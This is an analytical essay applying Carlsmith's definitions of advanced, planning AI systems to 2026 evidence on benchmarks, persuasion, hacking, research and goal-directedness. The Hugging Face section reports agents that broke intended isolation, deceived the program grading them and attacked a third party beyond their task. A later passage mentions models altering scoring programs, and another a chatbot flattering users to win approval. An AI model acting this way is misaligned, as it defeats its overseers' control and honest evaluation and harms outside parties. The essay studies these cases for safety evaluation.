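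People can also do some of the sub-tasks. A human panel could replace the legality judge, and Carlsmith thinks such arrangements may be a useful check. But he says that if a person's contribution doesn't meaningfully constrain the overall behaviour, it may not matter whether a person or a machine makes it. For example, a manager who approves 500 plans a day without reading them has little effect on what the company pursues.

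At the other extreme, Carlsmith counts agent-like systems, such as nations and corporations, as human if human agents are a central part of them. An ordinary company that uses AI is therefore not an AI system, however well it plans. He doesn't say exactly when an increasingly automated company stops counting as human. A reasonable test is whether the people in it still reject plans, and whether the plans change as a result.

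### One model, two scores

The choice of entity can also greatly change a measured ability. ARC-AGI-3 tests players on unfamiliar games whose rules they have to work out. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, which runs the test. The higher score also cost less, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

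The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes that it selects. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's reasoning state between requests, in a form that outsiders can't read. It also condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse its earlier work.

ARC Prize reports that Astra turned the unfamiliar games into compact models, writing their mechanics as logical rules. This may explain why memory made such a difference. A player builds such a model during the game, so it isn't in the weights at the start, and the harness determines how much of it is available for the next move. Part of the world model therefore belongs to the running system in the table of candidates.

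The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra, with its reasoning effort set to "none", still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than it scored at maximum reasoning in the standard harness. The article also says that many news reports, including one from The Next Web, mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The older model's score came from the standard harness, so part of the apparent gap between the two models was due to the different software.

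OpenAI had already found a similar effect in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes tests of GPT-5.6 Sol with a harness that retained the model's reasoning and condensed long conversations. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved any level after the first, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the harness. OpenAI was testing its own model and had an interest in finding settings that raised the score, but the later result from ARC Prize makes the general effect easier to believe.

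Skill at these games doesn't by itself give anyone much power, so neither of Astra's scores shows advanced capability in Carlsmith's sense. But the harness could also change a model's score on a test of hacking or scientific research. If the best human experts scored 80% on such a test, the same model might score well below them with one harness and well above them with another. Calling either result "the model's score" would hide the fact that the harness made the difference.

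### Choosing the entity

The EU AI Act already separates some of these candidates, placing one set of duties on providers of general-purpose AI models and others on companies that provide or use AI systems. Under the Act, a model becomes part of an AI system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. The developer of Max's language model and the company that built Max may therefore have different duties. This helps establish who is legally responsible, but the planner could still be something larger than either product, such as a group of agents from several companies.

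A workable rule for classification is to judge the smallest entity whose objectives and world model explain the behaviour. "Explain" can be read in the sense of Carlsmith's predictive standard, meaning that treating the entity as a planner should let someone predict what happens.

Applying the rule starts with a particular behaviour and a small candidate entity. For example, Max avoids emailing the same factory twice. The weights can't explain this, because they contain no record of the emails. The current conversation might explain it for a few hours. Once the conversation is too long for the model to process, the explanation has to include the notes, and so the scaffold that stores them. The purchasing department needs to be included only if its staff are deciding which factories to contact.

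Replacing a part can help to locate an objective. Suppose the developer swaps Max's language model for another of similar ability. If the new model also looks for cheap suppliers, that objective was probably in the instructions. If the old model lied to factories and the new one doesn't, some of what Max was pursuing probably came from the old model's weights.

An evaluator should choose the smallest adequate entity, because otherwise almost anything could pass the capability test. Max could be credited with the skills of the engineers who maintain it, and eventually with those of the whole economy. But the entity must also be large enough, because an evaluator who judged one component at a time would miss the planner in Carlsmith's company.

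A group of agents could be an APS system whose members are also APS systems, just as a committee of planners can have its own plan. Under the rule, the evaluator chooses the smallest entity that explains a given behaviour, so the choice can vary with the behaviour. The evaluator should then apply all three of Carlsmith's tests to that entity.

When nobody has deployed a system yet, an evaluator has to consider the setups in which people are likely to use it. Astra's two scores are a good reason to include a scaffold that preserves the model's work, since a verdict based on a poor scaffold could be out of date as soon as someone writes a better one.

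### Who had the plan in the Hugging Face incident?

A difficult case for this rule occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of cybersecurity exercises. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but roughly 1,200 of them began exchanging messages on a shared board. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research.

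Published accounts differ about who acted. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack to "OpenAI models", mainly one internal research model. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes an organisation with a hierarchy and a "new boss". Wijk and colleagues refer to both individual agents and a "collective".

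There is some case for blaming the model. About 95% of the agents involved were instances of the internal research model, and nearly all the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. Their shared weights may help explain why they reacted so similarly. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase, more than 90% quickly joined in, and many showed a general inclination to help their "peers". But most of the agents that OpenAI launched never used the board, and the weights can't explain why one instance joined the attack while another, identical at the start, worked on its own exercise.

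The "new boss" is a less convincing candidate than it sounds. The agent that created the board later passed its notes to a successor with the same exercise and a much larger computing budget. The successor gave out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators sampled at random, nine had received work traceable to it. Most of this work was meant to deceive the "scorer", the program that the agents believed would grade them.

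The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that project, but the successor was not its main coordinator. The successor's predecessor had prompted the initial search for a way in. Another agent made the first breakthroughs, and others then divided up the work. The successor contributed some assignments and seemed to disengage when they produced nothing it could use. Wijk and colleagues describe no agent whose plan covered the whole attack.

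Individual agents did have their own reasons for joining. The investigators used an AI system to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions to their exercises or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 were following a direct assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the collective. The categories overlap, and the investigators had no time to check them in detail. They also found that many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something useful.

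Under the rule, the entity that decided to join was an individual agent, including its scaffold and the messages it had read. Its written instructions are not enough to explain the decision, because they told it to solve the exercise in one permitted way, and many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task. Including the people at OpenAI who launched the exercises would not help either, because they had not asked for the attack.

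Other behaviour makes sense only at the level of the group. Some agents volunteered for experiments that put their own exercises at risk and could benefit only the others. In several projects, the agents together reached milestones that Wijk and colleagues think even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. What an agent had learned stayed on the board after that agent stopped. The board also affected decisions. When one agent proposed emailing a stranger for access to some data, another vetoed the idea as manipulative, and the first agent dropped it.

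The group did not always behave like a single planner. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, got no reply and went ahead. Agents overwrote each other's work, and one accidentally acted under another's name. Still, Carlsmith doesn't require a planner to be well organised or have constant objectives. The group had a widely shared aim, a record of what its members had learned and a way to assign work in response to new results. Treating it as a planner would have predicted much of what it did.

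So the attack as a whole is best judged as the work of the group, which had a shared aim and many partial plans but, as far as the evidence shows, no single complete plan. A capability test could then count what the agents achieved together. To test strategic awareness, evaluators would have to check whether knowledge about power influenced the group's plans, since a fact that one agent knew but never shared may have influenced only that agent's work.

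The case that the plan belonged to the group would be stronger if other agents could have replaced the attack's coordinators. Early on 12 July a large number of agents stopped at the same moment, apparently because of some outside process, and the most important coordinators were among them. Activity fell sharply afterwards, but this doesn't show how much the attack depended on the coordinators, because many other agents stopped too and the attack was also failing to produce the information the agents were looking for.

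## Judging whether a system has advanced capability

After choosing the entity to judge, such as a model with its scaffold, an evaluator first tests it for advanced capability. The entity must outperform the best humans on some set of tasks that grant significant power in today's world. Carlsmith says it should "~fully automate" these tasks, where the tilde means "approximately". He admits that this standard is imprecise and invites readers who want a more precise one to use their own. Two people can therefore agree about a system's test results but disagree about whether it has advanced capability, so anyone giving a verdict should explain how they interpret each part of the definition.

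### Reading the definition

"The best humans" could mean the best individuals or the best teams. Individuals are easier to recruit for a test, and Carlsmith's preference for a low threshold is also a reason to use them. But he notes that the most powerful human actors have been groups equipped with technology, such as countries and companies. A system that hacks better than any one person may still be much less capable than an intelligence agency. Testers also have to decide whether the humans may use AI themselves. Comparing the system with unaided people shows how skilled it is, while comparing it with people who have good AI tools better indicates how much power that skill would bring.

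"Some set of tasks" could be very small, but a very narrow skill seldom gives a system power by itself. A system might write more convincing fraudulent emails than any criminal but be unable to use the passwords it received. A reasonable test is to ask which tasks would bring a person power if they did all of them superbly and were ordinary at everything else. For hacking, these would include getting into a network, moving through it and evading its defenders.

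The requirement that the tasks "grant significant power" excludes games such as Go. It includes some tasks that bring most people very little power, such as public speaking, because a brilliant speaker might have great influence.

"Today's world" could mean the world of 2021, when Carlsmith was writing, or the world at the time of the test. The time of the test is better for Carlsmith's purpose, because how much power a skill brings depends on the world in which it is used. A fixed date, however, makes verdicts from different years comparable. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, similarly measures a model's help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021.

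On a strict reading of "~fully automate", a system fails if a person has to help at any point. The tilde supports a more lenient reading, on which a person may do easy things, such as restarting a crashed program or supplying a password, but nothing difficult. If an engineer has to choose every target and correct every plan, the system has automated only the easier part of hacking.

### Persuasion

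The strongest evidence that AI systems can surpass skilled people at one of Carlsmith's tasks comes from persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments involving 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI system without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

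The researchers sought strong human opponents. They ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the top tenth to compete. They recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, and the researchers paid them to prepare. The researchers also recruited canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. The best performers in each group won up to £1,000.

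| Human persuaders | Number | Change in opinion, compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

During their coaching, the debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have said instead. They then made more factual claims, but their persuasiveness did not improve significantly. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of each human persuader in the first two studies, and none of the 318 estimates was higher than the average for AI.

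The AI systems' one great advantage was speed. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. So the AI systems may be no better than a champion debater at choosing what to say in 50 words. That matters if "outperform" refers to skill with words, but Carlsmith's definition is about results, and nobody who deployed such a system to win power would slow it down.

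In the fourth experiment, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. On average, people who talked to canvassers gave 6.6 pence more than the control group, and people who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years.

In written conversations between strangers, AI systems from late 2025 and early 2026 were more persuasive than the best humans anyone had tested them against, and they conducted the conversations without help. The result does not cover speech, or persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts. Hackenburg and colleagues add that experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians might do better than the people they recruited. If "persuasion" has to include winning over a roomful of people or negotiating a treaty, it remains an open question whether AI systems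 outperform the best humans at it.

### Hacking

Hacking ability has been tested on harder tasks, but not in a comparable contest with people. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute in April 2026, describes tests of an Anthropic model on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A full attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and the institute estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average.

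A month later the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. That version also completed a second simulated network, which no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

These results are strong evidence of automation, since the models carried out long attacks without anyone guiding each step. They are much weaker evidence of how the models compare with the best humans. The 20 hours is an estimate of how long people would take, so the test assumes that people can complete the attack, and a model that succeeds has shown only that it can too. The institute also gave the models access to the network at the start. Nobody was defending the network, and there was no penalty for setting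 off an alarm. A human expert might find avoiding detection the hardest part of a real attack, and these tests did not require it.

More recent claims concern real software. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of approved customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports OpenAI's claim that its researchers had used the model to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classed as high severity. OpenAI also said the model had helped to develop working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system.

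Many skilled people have searched Firefox and Linux for flaws, so this is better evidence of superhuman ability than success on an undefended test network. Mozilla's classification is also an outside check on part of the evidence. But the figures come from the company that sells the model, and they don't show how much of the work OpenAI's researchers did or what a good human team would have found with the same money. An evaluator who reads "~fully automate" leniently could reasonably conclude that the best current models have advanced capability in hacking, but the evidence is still incomplete on a strict reading.

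### Research and strategy

Research gives a more mixed picture, and the verdict depends heavily on which tasks the evaluator includes.

The research organisation Epoch AI built a test from problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues these problems, picked 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and that he considered especially difficult and interesting. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives results for five models, each with one attempt per conjecture and limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four solved none.

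The best humans had not solved any of these problems, so a score of 3% is not clear evidence that a model fails to outperform them. Most mathematicians would presumably score zero under the same limits. Requiring a formal proof may also hide some of a model's ability. When an OpenAI model settled a famous Erdős problem earlier in 2026, the ordinary proof took 18 pages, while a later version in Lean took 1.2 million lines of code.

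Epoch made further attempts with larger budgets, and Astra solved three more conjectures. By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 had solutions from any source, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. This is a striking change in two months. Adamczewski and Bloom explain there that such announcements are hard to interpret because companies announce their successes and not their failures, and often leave out the cost and the amount of human guidance. Because Bloom fixed the list in advance, outsiders at least know how many of its problems remain unsolved, but they can't tell from the number of solutions how many attempts each one took.

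Proving a conjecture that someone else has stated is only part of research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested more of the process in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, and further credit for experiments on rented computers. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers from 1 to 6, as if reviewing for a leading conference. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1, and both scores meant rejection.

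The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and fixed almost every technical problem themselves. Their judgement was much worse than their engineering. One of the two agents had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. When automated reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of rethinking the experiments. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in similar ways.

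The agents' failure on this test is good evidence that they lacked advanced capability in open-ended research. Passing would not have shown that they had it, because a leading conference can accept papers far below the best human research. The evidence is limited because the test used only two papers. The graders also knew that an AI system had written the submissions, and they had their own views on how to answer the questions. Developers have since released stronger models.

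Kirgis and colleagues mention other experiments in which agents beat human experts at improving a fixed measure, such as how fast a small language model trains. They say they don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies is like this and how much is open-ended. If most of it involves improving fixed measures, agents could give a company a great deal of power through research while remaining poor at choosing what to investigate. An evaluator who defined research as the whole path from question to published finding would miss this source of power.

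None of these experiments tests business, political or military strategy, which Carlsmith also includes. Strategy is hard to test because nobody can hold the same election twice, and a side with a better strategy may still lose to a side with more money. A simulated company would allow repeated trials, but success might depend on quirks of the simulation. An evaluator without reliable results on strategy should leave that domain undecided. This need not delay the verdict, because a system that clearly qualifies through hacking has advanced capability even if it is bad at military strategy.

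### When a skill brings little power

A high score does not by itself show that a system has power, because the effect it measures can fade. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues again contacted participants from the first three studies, five to ten months after most of the conversations. Among those who replied, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

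Scale could make up for some of this. For example, holding a 14-minute conversation with each of a million voters would take human canvassers about 230,000 hours, while copies of an AI system could hold many of the conversations at once. But someone would still have to get a million people to talk to a stranger for 14 minutes, and the persuasion scores don't measure how hard that would be, because the participants in the experiments were paid volunteers.

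A skill also brings less power once many people have it. GPT-6 Cyber's discoveries in Linux would be valuable to an attacker who alone knew about them. OpenAI says it has already reported 304 critical findings to Linux's maintainers, with proposed fixes. Once users install the fixes, an equally capable system will find less to exploit. An evaluator who compares the system only with unaided human hackers would miss this drop.

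The same could happen with persuasion if both sides in an election used equally good systems. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that power might then pass to the companies that supply the systems, which could decide which positions their models can be used to promote. In that case persuasive AI would still greatly affect politics, but the AI systems themselves might gain no power.

Finally, the skill has to be one that the system would use in seeking power. Like Carlsmith's hacker who turns to journalism, a system that proves theorems better than any mathematician might try to gain power by a method it is bad at, such as persuading its operators to give it more computers. A system might also have a skill that would help it gain power but not use it for that purpose. In the persuasion experiments, the AI systems argued for positions that the researchers assigned to them, which shows that they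 could persuade people but not that they would do so for purposes of their own. Such a system can still have advanced capability, since Carlsmith's definition concerns only what a system is able to do, but judging whether the skill is dangerous also requires asking whether the system's plans would rely on it.

### Developers' own thresholds

AI companies set capability thresholds too, mainly to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability and sets two levels for each. A model at the High level must have adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level must have them during development as well.

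| Category and level | What the model can do | Does this imply advanced capability? |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry, High | Help people with basic training create known threats | No. The model may know less than an expert |
| Biology and chemistry, Critical | Help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or produce a biological threat with no human involvement | Not always. Helping an expert is not automation, and human experts can already produce known threats |
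| Cybersecurity, High | Remove obstacles to large-scale hacking, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets | Not always. Less skilled attacks could still be cheap and numerous |
| Cybersecurity, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of all severities in many well-protected critical systems, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal | Probably, for hacking |
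| AI self-improvement, High | Help every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | No. This describes an assistant |
| AI self-improvement, Critical | Fully automate AI research, either as a superhuman research scientist or by cutting the time for a generation of progress to a fifth | Yes, for AI research |

OpenAI's thresholds differ from Carlsmith's standard mostly because OpenAI has a different purpose. A model that helps thousands of amateurs make a known poison could cause a disaster without surpassing any chemist, so OpenAI has good reason to restrict it. Carlsmith is interested in what a system could do for itself, and only OpenAI's Critical levels for cybersecurity and self-improvement come close to his standard.

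A system could also have advanced capability without crossing any of OpenAI's thresholds. Persuasion, for example, isn't one of the framework's three tracked categories, and it isn't on the list of other capabilities that need more research. An evaluator who judged that the AI systems in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments had advanced capability couldn't use the framework to confirm or refute that judgment.

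Evaluators should check how firmly a developer has stated its finding. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) only that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. That justified tighter security, but it would have left Astra's place in Carlsmith's classification uncertain. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company believed that Astra met the threshold when it had the right tools and access. The thresholds may also change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework, so a "Critical" rating is useful evidence only together with the definition that applied at the time.

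### Carlsmith's stricter threshold

The precise threshold Carlsmith prefers is the point at which unaided machines do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. This threshold would settle several of the doubtful cases, because success at persuasion or hacking would no longer be enough, and the agents' failure at open-ended research would rule them out.

The stricter standard would also require an evaluator to compare costs. Astra's five solutions to Erdős problems cost Epoch more than $220,000 in computing across all its attempts, or about $44,000 each. The evaluator would have to work out what it would cost for mathematicians to solve the same problems, which might be far more. Carlsmith's ordinary definition does not require this comparison, because a system that is good at hacking can be dangerous even if it is expensive to run.

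The stricter standard is also awkward to apply to a single system, since it describes what machines can do collectively. Ten thousand specialised machines might meet it together even if each could do only one job.

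## Judging whether a system plans in pursuit of objectives

A system can have advanced capability without making plans. For example, a program might find more security flaws than any human expert by comparing each line of code with an enormous list of known mistakes. The planning test distinguishes this program from one that looks for flaws because of what it could do with them.

### What counts as planning

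A planner in Carlsmith's sense predicts what its possible actions would lead to and picks one whose outcome rates highly by its objectives. One of his examples is a person who works out the safest way to cut down a tree and then does it. The person uses a model of the world to predict where the trunk would land after each possible cut, and has an objective that favors the cuts that miss the house. If the tree hits the house, the person may have predicted badly, by misjudging the lean of the trunk, or may have had the objective of hitting the house. These two explanations lead to different predictions about what the person will do with the next tree.

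Some computer programs follow these steps literally, by scoring many possible sequences of actions or by working backwards from a desired result. People disagree about whether human brains do anything similar. Carlsmith avoids that dispute with his predictive standard, which counts a system as a planner if treating it as one gives the right predictions. The mechanism inside may be a search algorithm or a large collection of learned habits. He points out that all complex thinking consists of many simple steps, so finding simple rules inside a system doesn't show that it isn't planning.

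The standard would be too easy to meet if it covered only familiar situations, since anyone can predict that a washing machine will rinse after it washes. Treating something as a planner is most informative when the situation is new. A traveller whose flight is cancelled will probably look for another flight or a train, even if nobody has seen her do either.

Objectives can be unwritten or short-term, and Carlsmith lists several other things that a planner does not need, including expected-utility maximisation, which means always choosing the action with the best average result after weighting each possible result by its probability. A planner may settle for something good enough. (How inconsistent its objectives can be is a separate dispute.) It also does not have to plan constantly, since people pull a hand away from a hot stove by reflex and still plan holidays. A system can plan without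 learning after training, when its weights no longer change. Its plans do not have to be about the outside world and may concern only how it divides its own computing effort.

He also doesn't assume that it will be easy to tell whether a system is planning.

Reaching the same end repeatedly does not show that a system is planning. A forest fire tends to burn down the forest wherever it starts, but someone who treated it as a planner would make bad predictions about how it spreads. A planner that wanted to burn the forest might wait for the wind to change before approaching a strip that firefighters had cleared, while a fire just burns whatever fuel it reaches. Carlsmith emphasises planning partly because people readily say that a microwave is "trying" to warm their food, but are less tempted to say that it is planning to.

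### Writing a plan and acting on one

The model in Carlsmith's business-plan example might forecast sales, compare three locations and recommend the cheapest without having any objective that the business would advance. If the prompt asked for a disastrous plan instead of an excellent one, the model would presumably write it just as readily.

If a chatbot writes a business plan, Carlsmith would count this as planning only if the chatbot wrote it to promote an objective of its own, which might have little to do with the plan's contents. Suppose training has led the chatbot to seek its users' approval, and it writes an optimistic plan because it predicts that they will like one. The chatbot is planning, but its objective is approval, which it could get even if the business later failed.

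Carlsmith adds that the output of a model like GPT-3 may not reveal whether the model is planning in pursuit of objectives. Two chatbots could write identical business plans, one by continuing a familiar kind of document and the other by choosing what would please the reader. An evaluator has to vary the situation or examine the computation that produced the text to tell them apart.

### Tests of behaviour

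Many behavioural tests develop an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he described predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and expecting it to act on them. If this works reliably, in Dennett's view, the thing really is such an agent. Carlsmith's predictive standard is similar, though he doesn't take a position on what beliefs and desires ultimately are.

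One difficulty is that behaviour can fit a goal by accident. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use this example in *Discovering Agents* to explain why they define an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world in a different way.

"Discovering Agents" illustrates its definition of an agent with a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares. There is a 90% chance that some cheese is in the right-hand square and a 10% chance that it is in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intended only 75% of the time and slips the opposite way the other 25%. If it heads right, it can get the cheese without slipping (0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675) or by slipping when the cheese is on the left (0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025), so its chance of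 success is 70%, compared with 30% if it heads left.

Suppose an experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left and gives the mouse enough trials to notice. A mouse that wants the cheese should start heading left. The experimenter could also leave the cheese on the right and make the ice so slippery that the mouse slides to the opposite side 75% of the time. Heading left would then be the better way to reach the cheese, but a mouse with only a habit of running towards cheese would still head right.

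A thermostat is not an agent by this definition, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on whenever the room was cold. But the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They say much the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, because these cannot adapt to such changes once training has stopped. Carlsmith is more lenient. He does not require a system to learn after training, and he accepts game-playing programs such as AlphaGo. Language-model agents are easier to test because an evaluator can tell them that something has changed. If a purchasing agent like Max learns that its emails are going to spam folders and starts using the factories' contact forms, it has adapted without retraining.

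MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. They calculate how much better someone could predict a system's choices by assuming that it was pursuing a certain goal than by guessing at random. They call the result maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG):

MEG = max over m of E[ Σ ( log m(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here d is the system's choice in situation s, n is the number of options, and m(d | s) is the probability that a prediction m gives to that choice. Σ sums over all the system's decisions, and E averages over what it actually does. Each m assumes the system pursues the goal with a certain degree of success and otherwise behaves as randomly as possible. The formula uses whichever m predicts best.

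In the paper's example, a mouse knows which of two squares contains cheese and goes there 80% of the time. The best prediction gives 80% to that square and 20% to the other. With natural logarithms, its average score is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing scores log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, while one that went there 60% of the time would have an MEG of only 0.02. A mouse that avoided the cheese 80% of the time would also have an MEG of 0.19, because the formula counts avoiding an outcome as equally goal-directed as seeking it.

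MEG can be low even when behaviour is optimal. MacDermott and colleagues simulated a character that had to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. When they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, the MEG of optimal behaviour fell, because more ways of behaving would now succeed and success was weaker evidence that the character was aiming for the goal. Tasks with more decisions also allow higher MEG, so comparing scores from different tasks is risky.

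The score also depends on which outcomes the evaluator chooses. If they include the system's own actions, anything that responds the same way every time can appear perfectly goal-directed, since its goal might be to respond that way. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would not be very informative. For a coding agent, it would make more sense to score the state of the program, such as whether its tests pass. But a high score doesn't establish planning. A mouse that always ran towards the smell of cheese by reflex would get the same 0.69 as one that had worked out the consequences, because MEG measures behaviour only under the conditions of the test.

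A low score may also reflect a lack of skill. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) try to correct for this by comparing what a model achieves with what its abilities would allow:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

Suppose a model builds towers that average 16.5 cm high, when random choices would give 15 cm and full use of its abilities would give 17 cm (the numbers are invented). The model gains 1.5 cm over random choices out of a possible 2 cm, so its goal-directedness is 0.75. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 if it makes full use of them.

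The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, using a simulated world of three to five blocks. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error of about 10%. The researchers also had the model measure a block as a separate task. They used its errors on that task to estimate how tall a tower it would have built if it had measured as carefully during the larger task.

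Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only a step towards building something. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then continued without taking more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to making full use of their abilities. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still didn't make full use of its abilities. The models' ranking stayed roughly the same across tasks, which suggests that the formula measures something fairly stable about them.

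Two other tasks show the difference between stating a plan and carrying it out. In one, a model knew the heights of the blocks and only had to say how it would divide them into two towers of nearly equal height. In the other, it also had to build the towers. The environment sometimes added an irrelevant Wikipedia passage to its replies, and it replaced about one action in five with a random one, so a model that followed a fixed list of moves would soon have been building the wrong towers. No model did this perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did almost as well as expected from their performance on the separate steps. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly faultless at building specified towers, but no better than the others when they also had to choose which towers to build.

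These are old models, and Everitt and colleagues measured only how fully they pursued the goal in the prompt. A model that stopped measuring early might have been pursuing another goal it learned in training, such as finishing quickly. By Carlsmith's standard it could still be a planner, just as a person who does a job carelessly to get home early is following a plan.

METR's time horizons measure how well AI agents handle long tasks. METR estimates how long skilled people need for each task in a set, mostly software tasks, and then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This is indirect evidence of planning, because long tasks usually include steps that depend on earlier results, and an agent that ignored those results would often fail. But a time horizon doesn't directly measure how far ahead the model plans, since the hours are based on how long the tasks take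 people. A model that completes a four-hour task in ten minutes by recalling a published solution gets the same credit as one that makes hundreds of its own decisions to complete it.

Cheating makes a time horizon harder to interpret. Suppose a model gets full marks on several tasks by altering the program that scores them. Its time horizon will be longer if evaluators count those runs as successes than if they count them as failures, and excluding them may give a third value. Yet those runs could be the best evidence of planning in the test, if the model devised its own way to get a high score and then carried it out.

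### Evidence from inside language models

Another approach is to look for a plan in the model's internal activity. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), studying Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote verse. They gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found activity representing the words "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. This suggests that the model planned possible rhymes in advance, rather than improvising most of the line and looking for a rhyme only at the end.

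The researchers found this activity using a replacement model, an imperfect copy whose parts are easier to interpret, and then tested their explanation on the original model. When they suppressed "rabbit", the original model tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. When they inserted "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases.

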